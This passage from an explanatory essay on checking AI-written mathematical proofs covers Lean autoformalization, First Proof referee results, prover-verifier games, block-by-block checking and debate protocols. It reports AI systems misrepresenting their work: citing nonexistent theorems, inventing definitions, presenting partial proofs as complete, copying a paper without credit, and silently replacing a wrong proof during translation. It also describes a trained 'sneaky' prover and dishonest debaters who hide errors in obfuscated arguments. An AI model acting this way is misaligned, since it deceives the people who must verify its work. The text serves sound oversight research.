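The last terms are the same once we multiply out the paper's version. The other terms differ because the paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead uses an inequality about derivatives, which introduces A. Neither bound follows directly from the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

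Such differences are unsurprising given how autoformalization usually works. The AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the target theorem, and any valid proof will do. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the submitted argument was still wrong.

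### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translation in general. Their proof extends the example of the undefined number r. A textbook lists polynomial equations and, for each, defines n as the least natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator would have to determine whether such an n exists, because if none exists, the text is about nothing. For equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can do this in every case, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which decides whether a given program ever stops. The task gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

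The theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. Bastounis and colleagues recognise that a trustworthy translator would have to answer "I don't know" in many cases. The translator could also state the existence of n as a separate claim and leave a `sorry` in place of its proof, so that the ordinary audit would reveal the gap. Human translators have no general method for these cases either. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where the AI system found another valid proof and no undecidable question was involved.

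The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had autoformalized 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find any of these formalized statements without a fatal error. Meta had checked the faithfulness of the translations mainly with other AI systems.

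Translating the Lean code back into prose, as in the round trip for certificates at J.P. Morgan, doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to check the return translation too. But AI systems can help find specific mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the two versions of Lemma 8.6 and of bound 10.19, it identified each difference in just over three minutes. Confirming the differences by hand took far longer.

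Formalization can also expose an error in the prose instead of silently repairing it. Before a workshop in July, Buzzard had two language models write an account of number theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave it to the company Logos, whose tool correctly identified one claim as false and produced an explicit counterexample. Buzzard had missed the error when he read the account.

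## Human judges of AI proofs written in prose

Buzzard could refuse to read an AI-written paper until someone sent him a Lean version, but readers often don't have that option. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

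That leaves more than 200 results that someone has to check by following the argument. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems and experts judge the solutions.

### Ten lemmas and a week to prove them

*First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions that 11 mathematicians had encountered in their own research and had solved but not yet published, to keep AI systems from simply finding the solutions online. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The mathematicians posted the questions with encrypted answers in February 2026 and gave everyone a week to attempt them.

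The publicly available models that the team tried gave confident proofs of all ten, and two were correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that an internal OpenAI model produced five proofs that appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to have six correct proofs, but experts disagreed about one.

These counts are uncertain because nobody formally graded the solutions. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board, and some verdicts changed. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. The company judged it incorrect six days after posting it, having seen the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI's staff also asked the model to clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems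 they chose the best of several attempts. This made it hard to tell how much the model had done alone.

One of Aletheia's attempts at problem 7 shows how hard an error can be to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a fatal mistake in the attempt's first argument, on which a second argument relies. An AI checker was likely to object instead to an unstated assumption that specialists in the area accept by convention, and so to reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. The researchers had to delete the second argument and state the assumption explicitly before they could test whether their checker would find the real error.

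### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second round, First Proof ran the AI systems itself and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians from different fields submitted unpublished problems with solutions of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each solution.
2. The contributors tried their problems on several leading models. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that First Proof selected.
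3. First Proof ran four AI systems on its own servers for up to 24 hours, with no human help.
4. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals and gave each solution to two or three referees.

The referees chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

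One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which answered each problem in a single query. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
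| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Technical faults left ProofCouncil with no output for one problem and corrupted parts of Momus's run. Overall, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

### What the referees caught

Some errors were easy to expose once a referee knew what to test, while others required a precise knowledge of the field:

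| Problem and system | What was wrong | How a reader could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Maps between rectangles, Momus | Two false inequalities on the first page | Enlarge everything by a factor c: one side grows as c⁴, the other as c⁵ |
| Maps between rectangles, ChatGPT | Cited a theorem that says almost exactly what the problem asks for | Open the cited paper, which contains no such theorem |
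| Weighted sums of coin flips, UCLA | Relied on a false lemma, supposedly from the literature | Construct a counterexample |
| Random heat equation, ChatGPT | Used a result about almost every starting point as if it covered every one | Know exactly what the cited result states |
| Matroids, ChatGPT | Left the crucial step to "standard arguments" | Know that the standard arguments are not enough |
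| Von Neumann algebras, Momus | Invented a definition of the property in question | Know the real definition |

The heat equation problem is the most instructive for an overseer. The question is whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both correctly concluded that it can't. ProofCouncil's proof was correct and took a different approach from the human solution. ChatGPT also presented its proof as complete, but a wrong citation concealed the central difficulty. The referees noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have accepted both proofs.

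Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the AI systems tended to prove the routine parts in great detail and skip over the hardest steps. Careful treatment of small points in a human paper is some evidence that the author was careful about the large ones, but this didn't hold for the AI proofs. Readers had to look for the difficult step themselves and check whether the proof dealt with it. In the first round, the mathematician Daniel Litt had noticed crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations in the models' proofs.

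Other submissions were easier to judge because they stated what was missing. ProofCouncil's submission made clear that it did not prove the theorem about rectangles, and the referees still found non-trivial progress in the partial solution. Momus was less consistent. On one problem, its submission stated at the start that the solution was only partial, but much of the rest read as if it were complete.

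A correct proof could also have serious attribution problems. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about paper Möbius bands followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, and even copied its labels, but never cited it. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. The solution passed with minor revisions under First Proof's rules.

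### Hours of reading and split verdicts

The referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 worked on both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT's solutions cost an average of about $12 each, while *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem. At the referees' pace, one person would need more than 300 working days to check the October results that lack a complete Lean proof.

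Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions also took mathematicians hours to decipher because they were so strange or clunky. All three referees agreed that the UCLA harness's proof about lattices was correct, but one found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was hard to check line by line. In another correct solution, the harness used "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to work out what it meant.

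The referees disagreed most about ProofCouncil's solution to the matroid problem. The solution cited two papers for a "fact" it relied on, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas. They agreed on where the gap was and that filling it would require substantial work, but debated whether it called for major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected the solution.

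Referees from the same field may miss the same errors, and First Proof did not plant errors to measure how many its referees missed. *RMA* (2026) describes a separate blind evaluation of solutions to First Proof problems, with at least three experts per problem. More judges give some protection against one person missing an error, but they add to the cost.

Letting an AI system do the judging would be much cheaper. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tested a newer UCLA system called Ansatz on the same ten problems. Its AI verifier accepted complete proofs for nine. This figure isn't comparable to the five that human referees had passed for the earlier UCLA harness, because Ansatz is a different system, some of its searches ran for longer, and Jiang and colleagues themselves distinguish the verifier's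 acceptance from validation by experts.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems with solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores could be negative, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Anthropic's harness Siege submitted no answer to some problems.

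In its press release, First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built on newer models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Each problem had at least one correct solution.

The systems' writing improved less than their mathematics. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. The best system was nearly always right on these problems, but its proofs were still often unpleasant to check. A high success rate can also make judging harder, because someone who has just read eight correct proofs may read the ninth less critically.

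### Training a model against a small verifier

Researchers had already tried, on much simpler problems, to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI worked with school arithmetic problems with known answers. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

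Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions less legible. In one study, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging those from a less heavily trained model.

Their remedy was a game between models, based on an earlier proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. Suppose the problem is "Sara buys three notebooks at $4 each, with $2 off every notebook. How much does she pay?" The correct answer is 3 × ($4 − $2) = $6. A deceptive solution might read: "Three notebooks cost $12. After the $2 discount, Sara pays $10." Training proceeds in rounds:

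1. A small model, the verifier, learns from solutions labelled as right or wrong. It gives each new solution a score for how likely it is to be correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a high reward for a solution that is correct and that the verifier scores highly.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a high reward for a solution that is wrong but that the verifier scores highly, such as the one about the $2 discount.
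4. The verifier trains again on solutions from both provers, and the next round begins.

The verifier is much weaker than the provers, so the helpful prover has to write steps that a weak reader can follow. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover might learn to use phrases that the verifier scores highly whether or not the solution is right. The sneaky prover is meant to prevent this by using the same phrases in wrong solutions, so that the verifier learns to ignore them.

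Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people who had limited time and had played no part in the training. As training progressed, these judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests that solutions a small model can check easily are also easier for people to check. The second is a warning, because the same training produced a model that got better at misleading people.

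The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method also requires knowing which solutions are right, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers. That is easy for school arithmetic, but for a new research problem someone has to judge the proof first.

### Research proofs in small blocks

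The models from 2024 are now far out of date. Later work uses harder mathematics and has shown that a model can be much better at solving problems than at checking solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

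Barkallah and colleagues, who include First Proof's Mohammed Abouzaid, use a language model to rewrite finished proofs rather than training a prover to write legibly. The model turns a proof into small blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks one block at a time, taking the results of earlier blocks as given.

In one of their examples, a proof first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite −d. Later it uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the block for the later step puts them side by side.

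The test of the method on research mathematics used 16 solutions that the referees had agreed on, all from First Proof's second round. Thirteen were flawed and three were correct, and the referees' reports listed 24 distinct errors.

| GPT-5.5 as checker, one run | Share of the referees' errors it found | Share of its objections that matched one of those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
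| Checks it block by block | 66% | 77% |

The difference is about three errors, so this test alone is weak evidence for the blocks. But the method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, and the advantage held for three models of different sizes. On those papers, the method still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

Because the rewriting happens after the proof is finished, it doesn't make the prover less accurate. But like translation into Lean, it can introduce a different kind of error if the blocks don't match the original argument. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in blocks from the start, which would bring back the prover-verifier game with a more precise idea of legibility. They measured how well an AI checker finds errors but did not test whether the blocks help human readers.

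### When nobody can find the faulty step

An expert could point to the location of every error in the referees' reports. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments where an expert couldn't do this. They had been studying debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The person doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because the honest system can point to the faulty step in its opponent's case. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could give a long argument that was wrong somewhere, without either side knowing where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

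Number theory gives a clear illustration. Take a 600-digit number N that is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. Someone claims that N is prime and divides all the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into a million ranges:

- No number in range 1 divides N.
- No number in range 2 divides N.
- … and so on, up to range 1,000,000.

If every line is true, N is prime. The only false line is the one whose range contains the smaller prime. To find it, the author or a critic would have to learn something about the factors of N, and nobody knows how to do that for such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. In this example, a fast test can at least show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, but no such test exists for most arguments.

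A trace from a model checker can't fail in this way. An engineer may not know which rule caused the collision at the crossing, but can see in the table the step where both lights are green. If the trace shows endless waiting instead, the engineer can inspect the loop.

The judge has no good rule for an obfuscated argument. If the critic must name the faulty step, a dishonest author wins by making the argument long enough, but if the critic only has to say that an error exists somewhere, an honest author with a long, correct proof can lose. Judges who checked a few random steps of an argument with one false line in a million would almost certainly find nothing wrong, and they might become more confident without being right, as some of the Bosch engineers did.

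First Proof doesn't show how common such arguments are in practice, because its problems had known solutions a few pages long and referees can only report errors that someone has found.

### Estimating doubts instead of locating the error

The main reply to this problem is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic no longer has to find the faulty step. In outline, the debate works like this:

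1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

For the number N, the estimator can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Together, these small chances are enough to reject the claim that N is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong. A prover who can't find the factors can't do that, although in an ordinary debate that inability protected the argument.

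An honest prover should be able to win by defending any step that the estimator doubts too much. But this works only if small doubts don't add up to a large one. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The estimator has undermined a correct proof although each estimate is off by only one percentage point, which is hard to demonstrate for any single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. If a proof needs all of its q steps and each estimate is off by at most ε, the result can be off by as much as

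q × ε

In a 100-step proof, the estimate for each step must be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point to keep the total error below ten points. A conclusion supported by several independent arguments is less sensitive to such errors, because it can still hold if one of them is wrong.

Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. In earlier forms of debate, the honest side might have had to solve an intractable problem, such as factoring N, to answer an argument its opponent had made with very little computation. The guarantee also depends on people judging the simplest claims correctly and on the two AI systems playing the game well.

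The result is a theorem about idealised players, so it doesn't show that training would produce AI systems that behave this way. It also leaves open how many true claims have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs are a difficult case because a single false step can ruin them. When the estimator wins by assigning a little doubt to each of a million steps, the overseer has good reason to reject the argument but can't tell the author which step to repair.
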